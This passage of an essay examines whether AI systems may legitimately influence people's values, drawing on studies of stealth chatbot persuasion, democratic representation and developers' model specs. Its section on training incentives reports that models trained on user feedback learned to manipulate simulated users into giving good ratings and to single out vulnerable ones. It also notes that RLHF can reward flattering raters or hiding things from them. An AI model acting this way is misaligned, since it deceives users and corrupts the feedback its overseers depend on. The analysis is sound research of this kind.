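People outside experiments seldom spend nine minutes debating a policy with a chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.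 Others used an unmodified version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. The true effect of quiet persuasion could be zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale detected a very small effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most opportunities to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions shifted no more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated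 the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Their suspicion would further limit its influence, because *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased.

This is good evidence against predicting election results from laboratory effects, but it does not rule out the loop. Public support in the privacy example rises by only 0.4 points in the first round. Velez and colleagues' 1-point estimate had a margin of error of about ±2.7 points, so they could not have detected a change that small. If each round lasted eight weeks, a hundred rounds would take about 15 years. A broad leaning could also affect answers on many subjects, whereas this chatbot pushed one policy. Velez and colleagues reply that outside auditors would find a broad leaning more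 easily, which is true if someone checks for it.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from a language model every day for five days. Personalizing the model changed how they felt about seeking advice and sharing information, but the study did not track their political or moral values.

### Influence as a by-product

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbots to change people's minds. Chatbots may also do so when nobody has asked them to. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes a study in which popular chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in answer to simple questions, shifted readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) adds that this could happen even when the summaries were accurate. Like the leaflet about the bypass, an accurate summary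 can favour one side by what it leaves out.

How a chatbot frames an issue can also influence people's decisions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people to decide whether to change American defence spending. Those who talked to a chatbot that framed the issue around particular values chose significantly different budgets from those who talked to a neutral one. The researchers chose the framing deliberately, so the study doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots frame issues this way.

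The evidence that AI systems change people's values is much weaker than the evidence that they change opinions about a budget. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's moral judgments moved in the direction a chatbot had argued for, and that the change persisted two weeks later. But only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result was barely distinguishable from chance. Judgments of particular cases can also change while the values behind them stay the same, much as Americans turned against Clinton's health plan but still wanted universal coverage.

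### When training rewards influence

The model in the privacy example is not rewarded for changing anyone's mind, but some training methods could reward this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. Engineers usually describe what a person wants with a single reward function, a rule that scores each action the system takes. The paper lets this function change with the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can affect.

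In one example, a man named Bob uses a recommendation system that can show him conspiracy theories. Each recommendation is scored by what Bob wants at the time. He doesn't want conspiracy theories at first, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores 100. The second cancels out the loss, and by the third the system has gained from changing him. A system that maximizes the total score will therefore make Bob a conspiracy theorist.

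The paper distinguishes influence from an incentive to influence. A system influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. Its training objective creates an incentive if all the best ways of meeting that objective involve such influence. The system in the privacy example influences the public without an incentive to do so, while Bob's system has an incentive. Removing the incentive to influence would not prevent influence that occurs only as a by-product.

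Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose, and find fault with all of them. Five are enough to show the pattern:

| Whose judgment counts | Reason for choosing it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can earn approval by changing the judge |
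| The person at the start | Later changes of mind earn the system nothing | It ignores good reasons for changing one's mind |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Their values can still develop | It gives up improvements that the system could bring |
| Every version of the person that could arise | No version does worse than without the system | The system may have to do nothing |

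Judging an AI system by the preferences people end up with resembles Mansbridge's anticipatory representation, in which representatives try to please the voters of the next election. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF comes close to this, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters raters or hides something from them can therefore score well. Regular retraining may not help, since Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories once he believed in them.

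Shortening the period over which a system counts its rewards removes some incentives to influence users, because slow forms of influence no longer increase the reward. It also leaves out long-term harms. A system that counts only the reward from its next step will recommend clickbait, even if users later lose trust in the system.

Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the idea later in 2024 by training language models on feedback from simulated users. Some of the models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, models could learn to identify them and behave well with everyone else. The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce manipulation, but it doesn't show how often this has happened to real users, because it didn't involve any.

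### Evidence for the whole loop

The loop also requires models to follow the people who give feedback. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback based on real survey answers. In each pair, one model received 90% of its feedback from Democrats and the other received 90% from Republicans. The researchers then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two models answered between 12% and 41% of the questions differently, depending on the starting model.

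In a smaller test, giving both models feedback from the whole population cut their disagreement from 32% to 4%. Such feedback may keep rival models from diverging, but it would not prevent the shift in the privacy example, where the developer surveyed the whole public every time.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for signs of the complete loop. In their theory, people tell an AI what they believe and then hear its summary of everyone's beliefs. They treat the summary as independent evidence, although it includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. In the next round, they report it to the AI with more confidence.

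Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 would mean trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group becomes permanently confident in a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, having both kinds of trust slightly above 0.1 is enough. But the people in this model never talk to one another, and Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge could move a real population away from the error. The theorem also concerns questions with a true answer. For questions of values, the comparable worry is that people's views become more alike.

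To test this, they measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than 800,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of the model replaced an old one, as they would expect from the loop. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When they followed the same heavy users over time, variety again appeared to fall on their main measure, but the result was too weak to rule out chance.

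Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. A new version can do different things, so people may have begun using it for different tasks. People's messages to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their values, since someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet may still care about religion.

None of these studies followed a population's values from one model to the next and back into training. A developer could get closer by regularly asking the same questions of a randomly chosen group who agreed not to use chatbots. In the privacy example, that group would still be at 40% after a hundred rounds, while everyone else had reached 65%. Such a group would be hard to keep separate, because hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week and its members would still hear the opinions of friends who use them.

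## How AI systems differ from elected representatives

The representative who campaigned for a bill until the district wanted it had won an election, had opponents, and would have to seek re-election. People who defend politicians' influence on what voters want usually rely on safeguards like these, so their defence applies to AI systems only if the same safeguards, or good substitutes, exist for AI.

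### The developer's claim

Suppose a company announces that its model reflects human values. The table sets out this claim using Saward's schema.

| Part of the claim | In this case | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The company | The company |
| Subject | The model | The company, by training it |
| Object | "Human values", as ratings, surveys and written principles describe them | The company, by choosing whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers |
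| Referent | The people whose values these are | Nobody, since they exist whatever the company says |
| Audience | Users, regulators and investors | The company chooses whom to address, but others can listen |

An MP also claims to be fit to represent a constituency, but voters chose that MP over other candidates, and electoral law determines who the constituents are. The company builds the subject and collects its own evidence about the object, as OpenAI did from about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. The word "human" also covers everyone alive, and most people have no way to tell the company that it has misdescribed them.

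Those who do hear the claim can reply, as Saward imagines an audience doing, "who are you to tell me what I want?" But a developer can simulate the audience too. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that each represent one person in a policy discussion. In an early experiment, a language model wrote the life stories of imaginary people. Agents interviewed these personas and spoke for them, another agent drafted a policy, and the personas rated it. The personas were easily satisfied, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Under Saward's test, this agreement would carry no weight, since no real constituency had accepted anything. The researchers used the simulation only to develop their method, and later recruited real people.

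An MP's vote can bind constituents who disagree with it, whereas users can ignore what a chatbot tells them. A single chatbot answer therefore needs fewer safeguards than a law. This argument is weaker when the chatbot's influence is too slight for users to notice, because they cannot then decide to ignore it.

### Seven democratic safeguards

| Safeguard | Do AI systems have it? | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
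| Authorization | Mostly no: users choose a product without choosing its values | Many accepted representatives are unelected |
| Removal | Partly: users can leave but cannot withdraw a model | They can leave on any day, without waiting for an election |
| Organized rivals who answer in public | Partly: companies compete, but seldom dispute one another's answers | Journalists and researchers can dispute them |
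| Public speech | Mostly no: conversations are private and often personalized | Developers can log and test what a model does |
| A constituency that can compare notes | Weakly: users are scattered and see different answers | They can post the answers online |
| Limited scale and variety | No: one model can talk to millions of people at once | Television also reaches millions |
| A stake in the community's life | No | A model has no career to protect and cannot take a bribe |

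The reply about authorization is correct but incomplete. The Political Studies Association lists unelected people who have claimed to represent others, from the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg to the terrorist Anders Behring Breivik. Such different examples show why claiming to represent people is not enough. Andrew Rehfeld's general theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, makes someone a representative if a relevant audience accepts them as one, and an AI system could meet that condition. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. But they were approving of an idea a year before ChatGPT existed, with no particular system to judge. Montanaro's comparison is more useful here because it looks at whether the people a representative speaks for are also the people who can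 demand an account. A company that claims to speak for humanity mainly has to answer to its owners, customers and regulators.

Users have some power because they can switch models, but this differs from voting out an MP, which changes who represents everyone in the district. A user who switches chatbots changes nothing for those who stay, and the company may never learn why the user left.

Public speech matters because it lets opponents reply. A politician who promised farmers higher food prices and shoppers lower ones would risk a journalist comparing the two speeches. A chatbot could describe the same farm bill differently to a farmer and a shopper, and neither would see the other's conversation. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to individuals made them only slightly more persuasive, so the main danger of private messages is that nobody else can correct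 them. This difference is one of degree, because voters also hear politicians through newspapers and social media feeds whose owners seldom explain what they leave out.

Testing can partly substitute for public speech. An auditor could ask a model about the farm bill in 20,000 separate conversations, posing as a left-wing user in half and a right-wing user in the rest. If the model's support for the bill differed between the two groups by more than about 1.4 percentage points, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Nobody could question a politician this thoroughly, but the test covers only the questions the auditor thinks of, and usually only the developer can check the results against real conversations.

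Users also need to find out what others have heard. Young expected constituents to be connected with one another as well as with their representative, and people in one district share local news, services and an election day. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on deliberation among randomly selected citizens. It proposes instead to study lasting publics and how AI might change the feedback they depend on. People who use the same chatbot do not automatically form such a public, although a scandal about its answers might turn them into one.

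### Scale and uniformity

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 (Faisal 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). India, which has the world's largest electorate, had about 970 million registered voters at its 2024 election. ChatGPT's users were free to switch, but OpenAI reported in early 2026 that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined.

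The number of people a model reaches matters most when every copy of it leans the same way. Suppose 400 legislators explain a bill to their constituents, and each explanation leans about 10 points to one side or the other at random. Most of the leanings cancel out, and the average is typically about 10 ÷ √400 = 0.5 points from neutral. If everyone instead asks one model with a 10-point leaning, the average is 10 points from neutral. Real legislators tend to lean with their parties, but rival parties lean in opposite directions, so their leanings still partly cancel out.

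Using several companies' models would help only if the models differed enough. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. The researchers scored how similar in meaning the agents' opinions on a topic were, with higher scores for more similar opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes about their users scored 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic scored 0.649. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words. These results give little support to the hope that using a mix of models will produce more varied views.

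### An AI representative for each citizen

Some researchers would address both authorization and uniformity by giving each person a separate AI representative. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes that every citizen have an agent, trained on that citizen's opinions, to vote on each bill. The agent would be a delegate in the traditional sense, and its success in that role would depend on how accurately it reflected the citizen's views.

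Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested such "digital twins" with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict those of the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also did better than a rule predicting that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their side.

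These twins had only each person's age, politics, education and similar facts, and none of that person's own choices, so they predicted what someone with those characteristics would want. Even the best would have voted wrongly about 23 times in 100. All six models were also less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education than for those with one. An assembly of such twins would therefore misrepresent some groups more than others, even though every citizen had one vote.

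Interviewing people first should help. In the later experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents (which they rated 7.6 out of 10), by sending an agent to speak for them (6.9), and by giving their views to a single AI that decided alone (6.1). On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, sending an agent closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and taking part in person, and on a measure of fairness it closed 82%. When participants compared the three methods directly, it closed a little over half.

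Participants' own preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 13.9 percentage points after their agents had deliberated and 15.4 points after they had taken part themselves. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without any deliberation, so it cannot show how much of this change was due to influence. But the results give some reason to think that even an agent representing only one person may change that person's preferences.

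Agents also differed in influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, personas got a budget closer to their own when they told their agents to write at length or cooperate less. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Citizens with equal votes could therefore have unequal influence because they bought from different companies.

Users can easily correct a personal agent in principle, but few do. On Habermolt, users could edit anything their agent had said, and a weekly email showed them the statement most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents said, or may not have checked. Tacit acceptance was already a weak part of Saward's test, and it is weaker still when agents speak in discussions their users don't know about.

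An AI system could also act as a trustee and vote for what it estimates to be good for someone. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 voter profiles written by GPT-4o. As delegates, four models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored the consequences of a yes and a no vote for that person from 0 to 100. One version combined the scores like this:

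Value of a vote = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a no vote scores 60 and 50. The trustee votes yes whenever α, the weight on the short-term score, is below 0.6. Whoever sets α can therefore decide the vote, and the model supplies all four scores.

When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, their votes on contested policies moved towards the position each model gave as its own. For GPT-4o, agreement with that position rose from 63% to 83%. Averaged across the models, it rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. Votes cast for Republican profiles also moved closer to expert opinion on subjects such as vaccines, with agreement rising from 68% to 87%. Because the voters were invented, nobody could check whether the trustees had served their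 interests. Edmund Burke, the classic trustee, had real voters, and he withdrew from the 1780 election in Bristol when he saw that they would reject him.

In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) recommend keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions but using them to strengthen public discussion, where citizens hold leaders to account. The evidence on digital twins supports keeping the models out of formal decisions. Chatbots used in public discussion could still influence opinion, so safeguards are necessary there.

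### Concepts that democracy needs

A more basic objection is that AI systems lack the ideas a representative needs. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) argues that democratic action makes sense only in terms of roles, responsibilities, relationships and shared purposes. A judge who passes sentence, for example, does something different from a stranger who recites the same words. The paper argues that training a model to predict text teaches it the words without the institution behind them.

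To test this, they gave three small open models pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "communal" and "independent", and recorded the difference in the models' internal activity. They then measured where 35 neutral situations fell between the two prompts, with 1 at the civic end and 0 at the other. In the main model, Llama 2, the scores were 0.81 for relationship, 0.22 for responsibility, 0.15 for purpose and −0.05 for role. The score for honesty, which developers deliberately train for, was 0.71.

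The scores are weak evidence that the models lack democratic concepts. The situations were everyday ones, such as a neighbour's grief, and a model that treats grief as private may still distinguish a judge from a stranger. Independence is also a democratic virtue, since voters and judges are supposed to think for themselves. Ceresa and Ceresa accept that a model may still produce sound civic language. They also expect that developers could train for civic concepts as they did for honesty, which would make this difference between politicians and AI temporary.

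### What law and design could change

Most of the safeguards that AI systems lack are missing because nobody has required them. A law could require a body elected by citizens to approve a model's principles, and let a regulator withdraw a model that failed an independent review. It could also give auditors access to conversations with names removed. Competition authorities could break up a dominant company, and developers could publish their models' usual answers on contested issues so that rivals could criticize them. Some of these reforms would be hard to carry out, because a product with users in almost every country has no obvious electorate, and people who ask a chatbot about their health or marriage have good reason to want privacy.

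Other differences would remain after any reform. The people who build a model must decide how to train it before the public can object to anything it does. Parents, schools and parties influence politicians, but nobody designs them for office. A law can change who builds a model or make the builders consult more people, but somebody still has to design it. One model also has the technical ability to hold millions of private conversations at once, and a law can restrict how companies use that ability but cannot remove it.

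The lack of a stake is also permanent, at least for systems like today's. A politician who votes to close a hospital may need it later, and will meet neighbours who relied on it. This personal stake is often missing, since rich legislators can pay for private care and Bono did not live in the countries he spoke for. But a model never needs a hospital, and it has no career to lose if it is replaced. A fine or a lost contract can change the behaviour of the company that trained it, so any accountability for the model's influence has to fall on the people who build and sell it.

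## Whether a reflexivity standard could license AI influence on values

A company that cannot point to an election might still defend its model's influence by showing that people can object to it and that their objections count. Disch judges systems of representation by reflexivity, meaning how far they invite and take up objections from the represented. A developer could borrow this standard and argue as follows:

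1. An AI system that many people use will have some influence on what they value.
2. People's preferences can count even if something has influenced them.
3. Influence is legitimate if someone invites the people it reaches to object, and takes up their objections.
4. So an AI system may influence people's values under those conditions.

Disch claims that influenced preferences can still count, and also holds a version of the first premise about politicians. Applying that premise to AI goes beyond Disch, and the evidence for it is thinner, because experiments have shown much more clearly that chatbots shift opinions than that they shift values. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) defend the extension with research from psychology and economics on how people construct preferences by using tools and dealing with one another. They call preventing AI systems from influencing preferences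 "an implausible goal".

The third premise goes furthest beyond Disch, who says that a system is more democratic the more it mobilizes objections, but one system can be more democratic than another without either being legitimate. The premise is also false as it stands, because a model could spread contempt for a minority while an office collected many complaints about it. A defensible version would treat openness to objections as necessary and add rules against deceiving people and against lowering anyone's standing as an equal.

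Disch's standard also concerns politics, where one decision has to bind everybody and the losers need a reason to accept it. It doesn't extend to private life, where a complaints procedure open to a million users can't entitle a company to change how one person feels about their friends. At most, the argument covers values that bear on shared decisions, such as how to weigh privacy against public safety. Changing someone's personal values would require that person's agreement.

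### Five conditions that someone could check

"Invite" and "take up" are too vague to test, so the table breaks them into five conditions and suggests a measure for each.

| Condition | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| People can notice the influence | Ask users which way the model leans on an issue, and compare their answers with an outside audit |
| Rival views reach them | Ask users for the best case against the model's position, and where they heard it |
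| Someone seeks objections from those who gain least | Compare these people's share of the objections with their share of everyone affected |
| Objections change the model | Ask the model the same questions before and after, and count the changes that answer an objection |
| The developer does not control the whole process | List who chooses the participants, writes the questions, decides on changes and checks the results |

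Most of these adapt Disch's requirements for political systems. The case of hidden pension subsidies shows why people need to notice the influence, since they could not oppose the subsidies without knowing about them.

Suppose an audit finds that a model leans towards privacy, and a survey asks 1,000 users whether the model favours privacy or safety. If 520 choose privacy, they may only be guessing, but if 700 do, many have probably noticed the leaning.

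*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, uses a rubric to separate distorted values from values that a user has genuinely refined. One sign of distortion is that the user later feels "talked into" a moral position. The rubric requires explicit evidence that the AI caused the change, so a change of mind alone doesn't count against the AI. But it detects only influence that users notice and mention, so it would miss the slow shifts that are hardest to object to.

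It is easier to check whether objections change the model. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the company's published account of how it wants them to behave. An outside body could use similar tests to find out whether a new rule had changed the model's answers or only the document.

### Three invented cases

A woman asks an AI assistant whether her mother, who keeps falling, should move into a care home. The assistant recommends the move, then gives the strongest objection it can find, that her mother would lose neighbours she has known for forty years. The daughter can see that the assistant is trying to influence her, and she has heard an argument against the move. But the assistant chose that argument, and it may have missed a better one, such as that nobody has asked the mother.

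The mother has the most to lose from bad advice, and she can't object to a conversation she doesn't know about. If the daughter rejects the advice, the model stays the same for the next user. So even an admirable answer fully meets only one condition and partly meets another. The other conditions depend on what the developer and outside institutions do.

In another case, a companion app tells a lonely man every evening that it has missed him. Over a year he sees his friends less and comes to think friendship is more trouble than it is worth. His friends were the people most likely to tell him the app was bad for him, so he now hears fewer rival views.

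The company surveys its current users and finds that 90% are satisfied. Suppose 1,000 people started using the app and 600 still do, of whom 540 are satisfied. If only 80 of the 400 who left were satisfied, the figure for everyone is 62%. The survey left out the people who quit, who had the most objections. The conditions expose this fault, which a satisfaction score would hide. But meeting all the conditions would not be enough here, because the change concerns the man's own friendships.

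In the last case, a company consults its users on whether its model should remember their conversations by default. In the week before the consultation, the model describes memory to anyone who asks as "help that knows you" and doesn't mention who can read the records. Sixty per cent of users then approve, and the company follows their wishes.

The company could say that it had consulted people and done what they wanted, but the users did not know that the model had framed the question for them, and the company controlled both the framing and the vote. An outside body could test how much the framing mattered by giving a random group of users the best case for each side before they answered. If 45% of that group approved, the model's framing would have added about 15 points and produced the majority.

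### Limits on changing one person

Other proposals focus on the individual. Kanwal and Tran would let an AI system pursue a person's wellbeing only within five limits. The system should not increase conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values, and the person should endorse the result when looking back. It should not shift preferences too far or add to the factual errors behind them. When the system is uncertain what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

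To limit how far preferences shift, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor:

Gap at time t = distance between expected preferences with the system and under the baseline

The gap between actual support and the baseline must stay below a maximum at every moment, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a second limit. The privacy loop, the running example, shows why the gap matters more than the speed of change. In it, a model slowly draws the public towards its developer's leaning. Support never rises by more than 0.4 points in a round, so a speed limit of 5 points a round would never stop the process. If support stays at 40% in the baseline, a maximum gap of 5 points would stop it in round 14.

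Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the maximum or the budget. Whoever sets them decides how much influence is acceptable, and Disch's standard would make that decision open to objection. Some of the limits could also help with the companion app. Kanwal and Tran's test of endorsement might not reveal the problem, because it uses the preferences the man has at the end of his year with the app, and by then he might sincerely endorse that year. Comparing him with similar people who didn't use the app would be more likely to reveal it.

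*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), the first in a series of essays on AI and value change, argues that values are malleable. The series then judges a change in values by how far people direct it themselves and can stop or redirect it. A man who suspects that he is missing something in jazz might go to concerts until he loves it, and he could stop at any time. Someone whose cult coerces its members into loving jazz has much less control. A person who comes to love jazz through a recommendation system falls somewhere in between.

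Ammann's approach suits personal values better than reflexivity does, since it gives the decision to the person whose values are changing. It is less useful for the privacy loop, because people can't redirect a change that is too small to notice.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a system designed to help people form the preferences it will then follow. In the larger of two studies, 21 participants decided what "respectful" behaviour meant for a simulated agent picking apples among other agents' orchards. A language model guessed which features of the agent's behaviour mattered to each participant, suggested others, and asked for a response. It then used the conversation to judge new situations as that participant would.

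The system scored 68% at predicting participants' judgments, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective conversation and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people considered dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the two versions scored 65% and 53%. In interviews after the first study, the system's suggestions appeared to have "actively shaped" participants' definitions of respect, although some people kept their original views.

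The improvement is hard to interpret because participants judged the test situations after the conversation, which may have changed the judgments the system had to predict. Only the reflective version had a record of that conversation, so some of its advantage could come from influencing people rather than understanding them better. Asking another group to judge the situations before the conversation would help separate these explanations.

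The design still meets some of the conditions unusually well. Participants could see and reject the suggestions, and what they said was used directly in the model of their own preferences. But one language model supplied all the alternatives, and all 30 participants came from the same university.

### What developers promise and whom they ask

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and encourage independent thinking, partly because nudging so many people at once "could have an outsized effect on society". Claude should also not encourage reliance that people would reject on reflection. The document says it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the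 person if they found out.

The framing of the memory question would probably fail that test, and the companion app would conflict with the rule on reliance. But Claude has to apply the test to itself, and Anthropic both trained Claude and wrote the test. Businesses that build products on Claude can switch off its balanced treatment of controversial topics, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. Several Claude models also contributed to the constitution and so had some influence on the alignment target for later models, though Anthropic disclosed this.

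OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganizes the company's rules around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That aim supports the conditions about noticing influence and hearing rival views, but OpenAI's models may not yet achieve it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

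Both documents mainly describe how a model should treat people. Whether those people can change the rules depends on other arrangements, such as consultations. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "help shape". It had tried this the year before, in a project described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

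OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the rules. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The consultation therefore had more effect than many public consultations do.

The 80% agreement rate is weaker evidence of public support for the rules than it looks. Participants saw examples rather than the rules themselves, and the model that applied the rules had already trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback and that it did not check the final proposals with participants. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. The company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, so the process did not meet the condition on developer control.

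Anthropic has asked many more people, but about broader subjects. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. They came from 159 countries, and many wanted AI to give them more time for life outside work, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company says it uses its research on users to change Claude's behaviour. However, the study included only Claude users, and interviewing more of them would not make up for the missing views of people who avoid chatbots or have lost work because of them. These people may gain least from Claude and have the strongest objections to it.

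### Can a company organize its own opposition?

A model can influence what people object to as well as what they want. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what is wrong with chatbots, and it mentions their tone but not the records they keep. If thousands of users get similar answers, the developer will receive many complaints about tone. The developer could then change the model in response to every objection it received.

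As with the passengers' party in Norland, an objection can count no matter who prompted it. That settles the worry about objections people make, but not about those they never thought of making. In politics, a rival party has a reason to raise what the government would rather leave out, but the chatbot's developer has no such reason. A regulator could compare objections from the chatbot's users with those from people who use other models or none. If 5% of users and 30% of the others mentioned records, the model's answers might explain the difference, which would be worth investigating.

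A developer could also create the appearance of contestation by accepting mostly objections that cost it little. Suppose a company receives 200 well-supported objections. Accepting 100 of them would cost it almost nothing, and accepting the other 100 would make people use the product less. If it accepts 60 from the first group and 2 from the second, it can advertise that it acted on nearly a third of all objections. An independent panel would need to sort the objections by cost before the company responded, because otherwise the company could call any objection it disliked impractical.

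Even a sincere company can't meet the standard alone, because reflexivity is a property of a whole system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes a related problem, "power without recognized authorship", which results when companies set rules for speech and access outside the institutions whose authority the public recognizes. On this view, a company can't give itself authority by running a better consultation.

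Developers would still have a duty to take objections into account, as individual politicians do for Disch, but whether their influence was permissible would also depend on other people and institutions. Suppose the same chatbot is available in Norland and Sudland, the two countries that closed their railways. In Norland, several models compete, newspapers test them, and a public body can order a review. Sudland has only one model, and nobody has the power to inspect it. Under this argument, a degree of influence could be permissible in Norland but not in Sudland, even though the chatbot gave the same answers in both. A company could also lose its justification without changing anything, for example if its last serious competitor closed.

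### Keeping a model away from its own target

The rival view is that a developer should minimize a model's influence on the values it is supposed to follow. A developer benefits when people approve of its model, so it has a conflict of interest when the model affects their approval. Minimizing the influence would avoid long disputes over which kinds of influence are manipulative and whether the developer has really listened.

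Carroll and colleagues found that the strictest safeguards against influence might require a system to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran take this as a reason to govern influence instead of trying to eliminate it. But even if influence can't be eliminated, there may still be good reason to keep it small, just as a city should try to reduce road deaths even though it can't prevent them all.

A better objection is that silence has effects too. If a model refuses to discuss whether employers may monitor their staff, people who would have asked it are left with what their employers tell them. Tying a model to people's past values can also hold those people back, as Tomašev and colleagues showed. Minimizing influence is therefore a poor rule to apply to everything a model says.

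A rule against influence works much better for the judgments that a developer collects to set the target. Many countries allow months of campaigning but ban it inside polling stations. Similarly, before consulting people on a question, a developer could stop its model from promoting any answer to it. The developer could also have an outside body write the briefing, and include people who don't use chatbots in the consultation. These precautions would have helped in the memory case, and they don't require anyone to settle what people's real values are.

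Quiet periods before surveys would do little about slow influence. After five years of daily conversations, a week without the model's opinions would not restore the views people held before, so in the privacy loop, a quiet week before each survey would leave almost all of the shift in place. People would need to notice the model's leaning and hear the other side years earlier, while they were still forming the views that the survey would later record.
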